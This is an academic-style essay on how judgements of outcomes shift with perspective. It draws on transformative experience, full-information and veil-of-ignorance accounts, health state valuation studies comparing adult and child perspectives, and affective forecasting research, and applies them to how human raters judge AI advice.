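Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something that she could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) points out that the two kinds of transformation create separate problems. Before having a child, a person does not know what parenthood is like. Even if she did, she would not know how much she would value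 it once she was a parent.

A woman without children doesn't know what parenthood is like. This supports the experience view, because parents do know and could tell her. But parenthood may also change her values, which supports the construction view. Parents judge parenthood by values that it may have given them, and Paul notes that having a child could be bad by the values a person holds beforehand and good by those she holds afterwards. If so, more information will not settle which option is better for her until someone decides which values to use.

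In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines an offer to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have accepted, and they say it is wonderful. Their reports may be sincere and accurate, but they made those judgements as vampires, and you would still be human when you decided.

### What a fully informed self would want

Some philosophers have tried to define a person's good so that it does not depend on when she is asked. On a full-information account, what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant, including what each life open to her would be like. Peter Railton gave an influential version in 1986. The account resembles Mill's test, but the competent judge is an imaginary version of the person herself. If the account worked, everyone would have a settled preference in principle, even if nobody could find out what it was.

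In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all the knowledge a fully informed self would need. If facts alone cannot show what a life is like, that self has to live each one. But some lives can be experienced only by someone who has not lived the others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who knows little about how people live elsewhere. Someone who has already lived in several cities cannot learn what that life is like from the inside, because she would still know about the alternatives.

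A defender could suppose that she forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. She would then need some set of values to compare them, but each life may have left her with different values, and information alone does not determine which she should use.

The order of the experiences may matter too. She might find a quiet life near her father a relief after an ambitious career. If she had lived the quiet life first, she might have found it ordinary, or come to see the career as a loss. If her verdict depends on the order, and no order is correct, full information does not give a single answer.

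Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone who had lived through all these lives would be very different from the actual person. The actual person might reasonably ask why she should accept this stranger's wishes as a guide to her own good.

These objections are weaker when the choice is small. To compare taking the job with asking for remote work, the informed self needs to know what two possible years would be like, and she could experience them in either order. If she preferred the remote trial regardless of the order, the user would have a good reason to ask for it. The objections matter most when the options would give her different values, as having a child might.

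AI researchers have similarly proposed that a system should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept this as a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but not when their values drift or are transformed, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Someone may also adapt to an oppressive situation, and her later contentment would be poor evidence that it was good for her.

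### Testimony, statistics and uncertainty

Paul's critics reply that a person can choose reasonably without knowing exactly what an outcome is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that new experiences resemble familiar ones. The resemblance gives a person partial knowledge of a new experience, often enough to judge how likely she is to find it desirable.

Paul anticipated the argument that people can imagine a new experience by its resemblance to familiar ones. She borrows an example from David Lewis, who had never tasted the yeast spread Vegemite. Someone could tell him that it tasted rather like Marmite, but this would help only if he had tasted Marmite. Her reply is convincing about Vegemite but less convincing about parenthood, because most adults without children have been exhausted, have loved someone and have worried about someone who depended on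 them. Testimony from parents can build on these experiences, though it may still leave out what is distinctive about having a child.

Decision theorists also have rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. With maximin, for example, a person picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Paul answers that such rules still require values for the possible results. Labelling the results "delicious" and "disgusting" is not enough, since a person also needs to know how delicious or how disgusting they would be.

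A critic can reply that uncertainty about intensity can be treated like any other uncertainty. Suppose someone scores a childless life at 50 out of 100. She thinks parenthood has a 60% chance of scoring 80 and a 40% chance of scoring 30, which gives an expected score of 60. She can then choose parenthood without knowing what it will be like. Paul thinks she has no basis for these numbers, because without the experience she cannot reasonably narrow the range of possible values at all.

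Statistics about parents might provide that basis. When Paul wrote, the findings were mixed, but many studies suggested that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives than people without children. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because of the averages. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally's own feelings play no part in the decision. But a strange way to decide can still be rational. Patients sometimes accept a treatment they dread because most people do well on it. Sally could also start from the average and adjust it for what she knows about herself, though Paul doubts there is enough evidence to guide the adjustment.

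Mathony and Messerli's meta-analysis of affective forecasting data found that people were no worse at predicting their happiness after transformative events than after ordinary ones. This would undermine Paul's argument if happiness were all that mattered, but she also thinks an experience can have revelatory value, meaning that it is worth having for what it teaches, even if it makes the person less happy. That may be a good reason to have an experience oneself, but it is a weaker reason for a rater to recommend one to somebody else, especially when a father or a child will also have to live with the result.

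Someone who does not know what she will value later can treat that as another uncertainty, estimating how likely she is to acquire each set of values and scoring the outcomes by each. But she still has to decide how much weight to give her future values relative to her present ones, and she cannot learn that from testimony or statistics.

### Choosing a perspective on moral grounds

If the facts do not determine which perspective to take, moral argument might. Paul acknowledges that some readers will conclude that moral considerations should matter more in decisions about having children, and says they may be right.

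The best-known attempt to fix a perspective on moral grounds is the veil of ignorance, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents or idea of a good life, and so could not favour their own position. He meant the device for a society's basic institutions, but a rater could apply it to a family decision by comparing the two pieces of advice as if she did not know whether she would be the daughter or the father.

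Raters behind a veil can still weigh the two lives differently. Suppose the daughter's year scores 90 and her father's 20 if she takes the job, while hers scores 60 and his 40 under the remote trial. The economist John Harsanyi, who also used a veil, assumed each person behind it had an equal chance of being anyone. On that assumption, a rater would compare the averages, 55 and 50, and favour the job. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off. A rater who followed him would compare 20 with 40 and favour the remote trial.

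The veil also fixes only one part of the perspective, namely whose life is at stake. A rater could still judge as of Friday or a year later, and from inside or outside the outcome. She would also need to know how good each year would be for the person living it, so lack of experience remains a problem behind the veil. Experiments can measure how people's answers change when they imagine being behind it, but whether they ought to judge from there is a moral question.

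Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would choose the perspective according to the role that an AI system plays. They start from their own version of the construction view, in which a person first evaluates each option by several separate values, such as income and closeness to family. Then, if she can, she combines these evaluations into a ranking, in a way that depends on the context. If she cannot, she has no preference between the options, and a rater who has to click on one of them records a preference that does not exist.

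They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, not people's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. They argue that RLHF already works roughly like this, because raters usually judge whether a response meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness rather than reporting what they would want as users. When a user faces a hard choice, they say, a good assistant helps her make an informed decision and leaves it to her, without pretending to know which option is best.

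Under this standard, the rater asks which response would do more to help the user decide. She no longer has to decide whether the job or the remote trial would lead to a better year. She can judge some of this on Friday, such as whether the budget is realistic, whether the response accounts for the father's health and whether it is honest about what nobody knows.

The standard removes only some of the difficulty. The user wants her year to go well, so advice that sounds careful but usually turns out badly is not good assistance. Raters may also interpret the standard differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. The standard would need more detail before raters could apply it consistently.

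### Who chooses the perspective?

The main objection to fixing a perspective by moral norms is that it moves the dispute to who chooses the norms. The user may want raters to put her own values first. Her father may want them to consider everyone affected, and the company that runs the assistant may want them to choose the advice least likely to get it into trouble. Each has a reason to prefer a particular norm before anyone has compared the two pieces of advice.

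Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate its standards, but the negotiators also judge from some perspective. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could produce copyrighted stories. The same users might answer differently if asked what would be right overall, including for the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, but whoever grants it has already taken a moral position on whose interests come first. Newborn children and people who will live in three hundred years cannot negotiate, so somebody would have to choose a perspective for them.

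A supporter of moral norms can answer that people often agree on a rule even when they disagree about a case. The daughter and the father may want different things this Friday and still accept that an assistant should put the user's values first unless doing so would seriously harm someone else. They would probably still argue about what counts as serious harm, but that is a smaller disagreement than their original one.

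A developer cannot avoid choosing a perspective by leaving it unstated, because each rater will then adopt one without recording it. Slovic describes a similar argument about informed consent by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps construct them, and MacLean thinks she should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. A developer who writes instructions for raters is in a similar position. If the instructions state a perspective, other people can criticise it, and researchers can test whether raters who adopt it give the same answers twice. Someone who rejects the norm behind that perspective could accept that the answers were reliable and still deny that they measured which outcome was better.

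## How far judgements move when the perspective changes

The construction view predicts that a rater's answer will change with the perspective, even when the outcome stays the same. Health economists have tested this many times because health services need scores for children's illnesses. Young children cannot do the scoring, so researchers ask adults, and they need to know whether the scores depend on whose illness the adults imagine.

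A rater can have good reason to change her answer when the perspective changes. Suppose she gives an illness 0.7 when she imagines having it herself and 0.8 when she imagines a child having it. If she thinks children adapt to the illness better, she has answered two different questions, and both answers can be right. If nothing she believes about children explains the gap, and she would withdraw one of the scores on seeing them side by side, she has made an error. The gap might also come from the method, for example if it asks her to trade years of life for better health and she hates the idea of shortening a child's life, whatever she thinks of the illness. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by checking whether she makes the same change a second time, whether her scores contradict each other, and whether the change remains when they ask in a different way.

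### Giving up years of life

Many of these scores come from a method called the time trade-off. The rater imagines living 10 years with an illness and then dying. The researcher offers her a shorter life in full health instead, and varies its length until she finds the two lives equally good. If she finds 7 years in full health as good as 10 years with the illness, the illness scores 0.7 on the QALY scale.

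Some raters would rather die at once than live 10 years with the illness. The researcher asks them to imagine 10 healthy years followed by those 10 years of illness, and to say how many healthy years alone would be just as good. If the answer is X years, the score is (X − 10)/10. A rater who answers 4 gives the illness a score of −0.6, and the lowest possible score is −1.

The calculation assumes that a year counts the same whenever it comes, but many people care less about distant years. Suppose a rater thinks an illness removes 30% of the value of each year she lives with it, and she discounts future years at 15% a year. She will be indifferent when

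0.7 × (1 − e^(−0.15 × 10)) = 1 − e^(−0.15 × X)

This gives an X of about 5.2, so the illness scores 0.52 instead of 0.7. If she did not discount a child's future years, she would score the same illness at 0.7 for the child, a difference of 0.18, even though she thinks the illness is equally bad for both. Lang, Attema and Lipman (2023) raise this problem in *The effect of duration and time preference on the gap*. Adults often give higher time trade-off scores to children's illnesses than to their own, and it is unclear whether they consider the illness less bad for a child or whether the procedure leaves something out.

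### Oneself, another adult or a child

Most of this research uses the EQ-5D-Y, a questionnaire that describes a child's health in five areas: walking, washing and dressing, usual activities, pain, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. Each combination of answers is a health state. In the worst state, the child has the most severe problems in all five areas.

Kind, Klose and colleagues (2015), in *Can adult weights be used to value child health states?*, asked 1,085 adults in Germany, Spain and England to rate eight health states from 0 (worst imaginable health) to 100 (best imaginable health). Everyone first rated the states as if they were in them. Half then rated the same states for another adult, and the other half for a 10-year-old child. Ratings for another adult differed significantly from people's ratings for themselves in only 4 of 24 comparisons (eight states in each of three countries).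 Ratings for a child differed in 16 of 24, and they were nearly always lower. In Germany, where all eight states differed, ratings for the child were 4 to 7 points lower.

Everyone rated themselves first, so practice or boredom could have affected the second set of ratings, but people who then rated another adult had the same practice and their ratings barely moved. A stronger doubt is that people may imagine better health at the top of the scale for a 10-year-old than for themselves. The same illness would then get a lower rating for the child without being any worse.

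Switching from oneself to a child changes both the person and the age. *Self vs. other, child vs. adult* (Lipman, Reckers-Droog and colleagues, 2021) separated these changes. In the study, 205 business students, with an average age of 19, valued five health states from four perspectives in random order: themselves now, someone else their age, themselves as a 10-year-old, and another 10-year-old. They used a rating scale first and then the time trade-off.

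The average scores hardly changed. Time trade-off scores were 0.03 higher when students decided for someone else, which means they gave up about four months less of the 10 years. Switching from an adult to a child made no significant difference overall. Lipman and colleagues argue that even 0.03 matters, because the typical health gain in published cost-effectiveness studies is about that size.

Individual students' scores changed much more. On the rating scale, students gave the same health state an average of about three different scores across the four perspectives. Nineteen percent of the students judged the worst state to be better than death from one perspective and worse than death from another.

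Careless answers alone would not explain these changes. Each student switched from the adult to the child perspective twice, once when thinking of themselves and once when thinking of someone else. If the changes were noise, the first would not help to predict the second, but the two had a correlation of 0.51 on the rating scale and 0.38 in the time trade-off. A student who scored an illness lower for themselves as a child usually scored it lower for another child too. Other students consistently scored it higher for a child, so the averages stayed almost the same.

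This result fits poorly with the averaging view, which explains changes in raters' answers as random errors that cancel out. Here the changes cancelled out, but they weren't random. A better explanation is that the students held different beliefs about childhood. In *Exploration of the Reasons Why Health State Valuation Differs for Children Compared With Adults* (Dewilde, Janssen and colleagues, 2022), people explained their scores by saying that children are flexible and resilient, or that adults have experience dealing with difficulties. Someone who holds either belief should score a child differently from an adult.

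The effect of switching between self and other looks more like noise, since the corresponding correlation was zero on the rating scale and only 0.13 in the time trade-off.

The students also made more errors when they imagined a child, sometimes giving a higher score to a health state that was worse in some areas and better in none. In the time trade-off, they did this in 15% of the possible cases when deciding for another child, compared with 6% when deciding for themselves. No belief about children can justify such an answer, so imagining a child made the task harder as well as different.

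### A stable average in Hungary

A sample that matched the Hungarian population in age and sex showed the same combination of a stable average and changing individual answers. Pangestu, Roudijk and colleagues (2025), in *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L*, analysed interviews with 200 adults who valued ten health states for a 10-year-old and then four of the same states for themselves. Across 772 pairs of answers, the average score was 0.28 from both perspectives, but in about a fifth of the pairs the two scores differed by roughly 0.3 or more. In 87 pairs, the respondent rated the state better than death from one perspective and worse than death from the other.

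Pangestu and colleagues also found that taking the child's perspective raised the scores of states people considered better than death by 0.03 and lowered the scores of states they considered worse than death by 0.08. They suggest that people become more reluctant to give up a child's years when life is still worth living, and more distressed by a child's suffering when it is not.

However, this pattern could have come from grouping each pair of scores by the child's score. If a respondent happened to score a state too high for the child, the pair was more likely to fall into the better-than-death group, where the child's score would then exceed the adult's. Scores that were too low for the child would collect in the other group and produce the opposite gap. Sorting the states by severity avoids this problem, and the differences were then small: −0.01 for mild states, −0.04 for moderate ones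 and +0.02 for severe ones. Only the difference for mild states was statistically significant.

The study also shows how a moral opinion can affect a health score. About a third of the respondents agreed that a child's life is worth more than an adult's because children have more ahead of them. Relative to their own scores, they scored health states about 0.07 higher for the child than other respondents did. They may have been unwilling to give up a child's years because they consider those years more valuable. Such answers are sincere, but a health service that wants to know how bad an illness is would instead be measuring how much people value a child's years.

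### When the method changes the direction

De Silva, van Heusden and colleagues (2025), in *How do Health State Values Differ When Respondents Consider Adults Versus Children*, reviewed 24 studies. In the time trade-off, adults gave higher scores for a child than for themselves in most health states, although many of the differences were too uncertain to rule out zero. Rating scales gave mixed results. When the reviewers combined the studies that reported averages, the gap was about 0.05 larger for some severe states than for the mildest one. It was slightly smaller on rating scales, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.074).

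Participants' comments suggest why people give up fewer years for children in the time trade-off. For *Valuing child and adolescent health* (Powell, Rowen and colleagues, 2021), 30 British adults in six focus groups completed the tasks for themselves, another adult, a 10-year-old and themselves at 10. They were least willing to give up years for the 10-year-old. They found it difficult to imagine a child, and they did not all imagine the same one. *Comparing heuristic valuation processes between health state valuation from child and adult perspectives* (Lipman and Reckers-Droog, 2024) describes people who felt "grotesque" giving up a child's years and did not think they had the right to decide. The same people also wanted to spare children suffering whatever it took, which should have made them give up more years.

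If this discomfort keeps the scores up, a method that provokes less of it should produce lower scores for children. Yu, Roudijk and colleagues (2026) used such a method with Australian adults in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods*. Participants chose between years in poor health and a shorter life in full health, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate scores from those choices. Nobody had to say whether a state was worse than dying immediately. The worst state scored −1.10 among the 955 people who imagined themselves in it and −1.42 among the 947 who imagined a 10-year-old. This method allows scores below −1. The share of all health states that scored worse than death rose from 26% to 42%.

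These were two separate groups, recruited one after the other, and only about a quarter of the people who finished the survey passed the quality checks. Even so, beliefs about sick children don't easily explain the results, because they should push the scores in the same direction under both methods. The disagreement resembles the one in the betting experiments, where people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

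Yet some of the differences in the Australian result look reasonable, because judging a child's health is a different question from judging one's own. Extreme pain lowered the score by 0.58 for oneself and by 0.89 for a child. Being unable to wash or dress lowered it by 0.41 for oneself but only 0.27 for a child. A general reluctance to shorten children's lives would not explain why these differences go in opposite directions. People may have thought that parents can help a child wash and dress, but that nobody can bear the child's pain for them.

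### How old is the child?

Researchers have also asked people to judge health states for someone else and changed only that person's age. In *Age dependency of EQ-5D-Youth health states valuations on a visual analogue scale* (Retra, Essers and colleagues, 2020), 311 Dutch students rated six health states for a person aged 4, 10 or 16 before a class, then rated them again after it for a different one of those ages. None of the six ratings differed significantly between a 10-year-old and a 16-year-old.

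People rated two health states about 3 to 4 points out of 100 higher for a 4-year-old. Both states involved a lot of problems with washing and dressing, which parents usually help a 4-year-old with. Ratings showed no difference for a state with a lot of pain. This again suggests that people were thinking about what the illness would do to a child of that age.

A larger study compared a wider range of ages in two countries. Essers, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of age dependency in Dutch and Chinese values for EQ-5D-Y*, randomly assigned 1,234 Dutch adults to imagine someone aged 10, 15 or 40, and 1,818 Chinese adults to imagine one of those ages or a 70-year-old. They used choices between lives, as the Australian study did. The worst state received these scores:

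| Age of the imagined person | Netherlands | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.63 | −0.34 |
| 15 | −0.45 | −0.37 |
| 40 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| 70 | not asked | −0.87 |

In the Netherlands, age made little difference except for pain and low mood, which people would give up more years to avoid for a child. In China, severe illness may have scored much worse for a 70-year-old because people thought the extra years were less worth having, not because they thought the illness itself was worse. Each score compares the harm done by the illness with the value of an extra healthy year. The estimated harm of the worst state was almost the same at 40 and at 70 (about 0.44 and 0.43 on the model's internal scale), but the value of a healthy year was 0.33 at 40 and only 0.23 at 70. This explanation is tentative because the internal scales also depend on how consistently each group chose, so they are not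 strictly comparable between groups.

Essers and colleagues also asked people whether they would have chosen differently if the illness had been their own. In the Netherlands, 62% of those who had imagined a 40-year-old said they would not have, compared with 36% of those who had imagined a 10-year-old. Many people therefore knew their answer depended on whose life it was and did not treat the difference as a mistake.

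### Lives in the future

Judgements about saving lives also change with how far in the future the lives would be saved. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households on programmes that would save lives now or later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving 6 people in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply a discount rate of about 7% a year over 25 years and about 4% over 100.

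The economist Shane Frederick doubted that people value future lives so little. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), he asked about present and future lives in several ways and got very different answers. In some question formats, people again showed a strong preference for the present. But when he asked them to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad.

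A choice between programmes raises questions that a comparison of deaths does not. Someone may choose to save people today because the other programme might fail, or because medicine may save the future people anyway. This reasoning is a prediction and does not show that she thinks future people matter less. The difference between the formats is therefore mainly an effect of the method, since everyone was considering the same century from the same point in time.

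The health studies show that a discount rate estimated from one task can fit another badly. Yu and colleagues estimated that people discounted the years of a single life at 15% to 17% a year. At 15%, a life saved in 100 years would count for about one three-millionth of a life saved today, and almost nobody who answered Cropper's or Frederick's survey seems to have believed that. Yu and colleagues warn that such estimates have ranged from 1% to 117%, depending on the sample, data quality and task design.

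In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) varied what participants had in mind when they thought about the future. They adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people (80% of humanity in their version), and one that kills everyone. Participants said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and extinction. Anyone who chooses the second difference thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because it also prevents all the lives that could have followed.

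About 23% of participants chose the second difference when they read the plain question. In another group, which the researchers explicitly prompted to consider the long-term consequences, about half chose it. The figure rose to about 77% when the researchers described a future that would be extremely good if humanity survived.

The good future changes the outcome as well as the perspective, so the step from 23% to about 50% better shows the effect of perspective. One explanation for that step is that people who read the plain question thought about the people dying and overlooked those who would never exist, and the prompt corrected this. But participants may also have taken the prompt as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. A control prompt that drew equal attention to the immediate deaths would help separate these explanations. Someone who still thinks the first difference is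 greater has not necessarily made an error, since philosophers disagree about whether it is bad that possible people never come to exist.

### From inside the experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in for life. Many philosophers have concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, which would count against using experienced utility as the only standard.

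Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that an experience machine had simulated their lives all along, and that they could now leave or stay. If people refuse to enter the machine because they want a real life, most of them should choose to leave it. When he gave no details of the life outside, 46% chose to stay. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed, and when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

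De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever they are used to, which psychologists call status quo bias. On this reading, at least one of the two answers is an error, because already having a machine life doesn't make it better or worse. However, someone could consistently refuse both to plug in and to unplug, because plugging in would mean leaving her family and friends, and unplugging would mean leaving everyone she has ever known, even if they were simulations.

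In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar. In his version of the original question, 84% of students refused to plug in. He then described a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing, and asked which life would be best for him from now on. The answers split almost evenly. This agrees with De Brigard's finding that the strong refusal depends on where the person starts. But Weijers also asked about a stranger's life instead of the respondent's own, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

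### Behind the veil

Veil-of-ignorance reasoning has produced some of the clearest shifts. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 people. In one, participants considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Some first did a veil-of-ignorance exercise, saying what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. All participants then judged whether pushing the man is morally acceptable. About 38% of those who had done the exercise said yes, compared with 24% of the others. In an experiment on self-driving cars, support for a rule that cars should save the greater number rose from 58% to 83%.

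Both groups finished by answering the same question, so the veil changed what people thought about the original dilemma. Further experiments tested whether people were just repeating their first answer or calculating with probabilities, and neither explained the effect. But this does not show that the new answers are better. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use a man to stop a trolley can reply that the veil hides what matters, because it leads people to treat his death as a one-in-six risk to themselves.

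Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) later found that the veil can also reduce self-interest. They asked people whether the last ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic should go to an older or a younger patient. People's own age affected their answers, but less so among those who had first considered the case from behind the veil. The original answers are easier to call biased here, since few people would defend a rule on the ground that it favours their own age group.

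Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil with real consequences in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. In five studies, 2,508 participants played a game in which they harvested trees, and some had much richer fields than others. They chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off players. Participants who did not yet know which field they would have were more likely to choose to help the worst off. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when a different choice would have benefited them.

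Behind the veil, people in Huang's dilemmas preferred to save the greater number, which fits Harsanyi's rule of averaging. In Weidinger's game, they gave up some of the total harvest to help the worst off, which fits Rawls's concern for that group. Weidinger's participants also kept to their answers when their circumstances changed, which suggests that judging from behind the veil can make answers more reliable.

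### Comparing the sizes

| Change of perspective | Source | Change in answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oneself to another adult, rating scale | Kind and colleagues | Significant in 4 of 24 comparisons |
| Oneself to a child, rating scale | Kind and colleagues | Significant in 16 of 24; 4 to 7 points out of 100 lower in Germany |
| Oneself to someone else, time trade-off | Lipman and colleagues | 0.03 higher |
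| Oneself to a child, time trade-off | Pangestu and colleagues | None on average |
| Oneself to a child, choices between lives | Yu and colleagues | 0.32 lower for the worst state |
| Age 10 to age 16, rating scale | Retra and colleagues | None significant |
| Plain question to long-term prompt | Schubert and colleagues | 23% to about 50% call extinction uniquely bad |
| Ordinary view to veil, footbridge | Huang and colleagues | 24% to 38% accept pushing the man |

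Averages in the health studies mostly changed little, while answers to the moral questions changed a lot. Part of this difference comes from the answer format. A slight change of mind can reverse many people's yes-or-no answers, but it might add only a few hundredths on a scale from −1 to 1.

Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. In 87 of the Hungarian study's 772 pairs (11%), the state was rated better than death from one perspective and worse from the other. It was better than death only for the child in 33 pairs and only for the adult in 54. If researchers had asked a separate group about each perspective, they would have seen only the net difference, less than 3% of the pairs. Schubert and Huang did use separate groups, so their figures are minimums. At least 27% of people would have answered the extinction question differently with the prompt.

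Some of these individual changes would have happened without any change of perspective. To find out how many, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question twice from the same perspective, which the health studies described here did not do. It is therefore unclear how many of the 19% of students who switched between rating the worst state better than death and worse than death would have switched anyway.

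## Whether lack of experience is what makes judgements go wrong

Most raters in the health studies had never had the illness they were scoring, whether they imagined themselves or someone else having it. According to the experience view, people misjudge such outcomes because they lack experience of them. If so, people should predict their feelings better for familiar events than for unfamiliar ones. People who have lived through an outcome should also rate it either consistently higher or consistently lower than people who have not. Psychologists have tested the first prediction, and health economists have tested the second.

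### Impact bias

In a typical study of affective forecasting, some people predict how happy they will be after an event, such as an election or a medical test, and others report how happy they are afterwards. The predictions are usually more extreme than the reports. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call this impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings.

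People can mispredict whether a feeling will be pleasant, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be, or how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) argue in *Affective Forecasting* that people are rarely wrong about whether it will be pleasant. For example, people can know that a massage feels better than a beating without having experienced both.

Psychologists have proposed several causes of impact bias. One is focalism, which is closely related to the focusing illusion. For example, someone looking forward to a day at the beach pictures the sea and forgets the sunburn and sandy clothes. Another is that people underestimate how much they will adapt, as Kahneman and Sugden noted.

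A third is the habit of judging a lasting state by the change that leads to it. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) gives the example of people who judge how happy a blind person is by asking how they would feel if they became blind. They are then imagining their own life instead of the other person's, and the day of the loss instead of an ordinary day years later.

Experience would not necessarily remove any of these causes. A rater who has moved house several times can still picture the farewell to the father and forget the ordinary weeks that follow.

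### A dispute about the question

Some of the apparent error may come from how researchers word their questions. Suppose a voter predicts that two weeks after her candidate loses, her happiness "in general" will be 3 out of 9, but she then reports a 6. She may have overestimated her reaction, or she may have thought the first question was about how she would feel about the loss. If she still feels like a 3 whenever she thinks about the election, she correctly predicted her feelings about the loss.

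Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that this misreading accounts for part of the bias. They proposed that people can predict how intensely they will feel about an event, but seem to fail because researchers later ask about their feelings in general. They supported this with a meta-analysis of earlier studies and their own experiments.

Wilson and Gilbert rejected the argument in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They said the meta-analysis omitted many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly, miscoded some of them, and merged experimental conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects. Merging such conditions could make a real bias look small, because the effects would partly cancel out.

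Levine and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they excluded and recoded effects as their critics recommended. Forecasts were still more accurate when people reported how they felt about the event, or how they felt immediately after it, than when they reported how they felt in general after a delay. They also said that new analyses ruled out focalism as an explanation for their experimental results.

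The two sides disagree more about the cause of the error than about the error itself. Levine's team accepts that forecasts are too extreme as predictions of how people will feel in general some time later, which is usually what matters when giving advice. The user who moves for the job will spend most of the next year thinking about other things, so a rater who correctly predicts how she will feel whenever she thinks about the move could still be wrong about how she will feel over the year as a whole. If the error comes from misreading the question, clearer instructions could correct it without anyone having to live through the move, but if Wilson and Gilbert are right, much of it would remain even then.

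The bias also does not appear in every study. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, point out that some studies find underestimation and others find accurate forecasts. They report that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" or "failure" in their titles. Researchers looking for errors may have chosen events that tend to produce them.

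### Familiar and unfamiliar events

If lack of experience causes forecasting errors, the errors should be largest for events unlike anything a person has been through. L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experience implies the same. Mathony and Messerli tested this prediction using the 84 studies in Levine's meta-analysis. They sorted the events into transformative ones, such as a serious disease, and ordinary ones, such as a football game, which people had probably been through before and which would not change them much. They excluded studies that fitted neither group and those that asked about particular emotions instead of happiness.

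This left four studies of transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of ordinary events, with 4,104. For each study, they measured the gap between predicted and reported happiness in standard deviations. The weighted average gap was 0.706 for transformative events and 0.697 for ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.49).

They also ran an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. They set the margin at 0.24 standard deviations, the smallest effect they had found researchers treating as clinically relevant, and concluded that any difference was smaller than that. People were wrong by about the same amount whether or not they had been through something similar, which counts against inexperience as the main cause.

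The evidence for equivalence is weaker than the test suggests. The test's precision comes from treating thousands of participants as independent observations, although only four studies concerned transformative events. If the true gap typically varied by 0.4 standard deviations between studies, the average of four studies would have a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, wider than the equivalence margin of 0.24.

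Mathony and Messerli also ignored the direction of the errors, so that overestimates and underestimates would not cancel out. If people overestimated one kind of event and underestimated the other by the same amount, they would find no difference between the two. They also had to assume that the two kinds of event differed systematically only in being transformative, which is doubtful when comparing a disease with a football game.

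*Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021) measured experience more directly. The researchers asked 295 people in the main hall of a Belgian hospital to name a personal event due in four weeks, such as a grandson's first birthday or a dinner at a mother-in-law's house. Participants said how many times they had been through such an event and predicted how good they would feel afterwards, from 1 to 10. The researchers telephoned them within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt.

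The number of times people had been through the event did not predict their error. Christophe and Hansenne cite an earlier meta-analysis that also found no effect of familiarity. But they measured whether forecasts were too high or too low, so their analysis could have missed it if experience made errors smaller in both directions.

Experience might not help much because people tend to misremember their forecasts as having matched what they later felt. Someone who wrongly expected to be miserable after a move may not remember the mistake, and so may repeat it before the next move.

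### Predicting tomorrow and next week

A stricter test is to ask about something everyone has done many times. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 Australian adults to predict how they would feel over the coming week and, every evening, how they would feel the next day. A phone app asked them nine times a day how they felt at that moment. They also rated how they had felt over each day and over the whole week. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

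| Forecast | Average error against feelings reported in the moment | Average error against feelings recalled afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive feelings tomorrow | 3.3 too high | 2.1 too high |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | 5.7 too high | Not significant |
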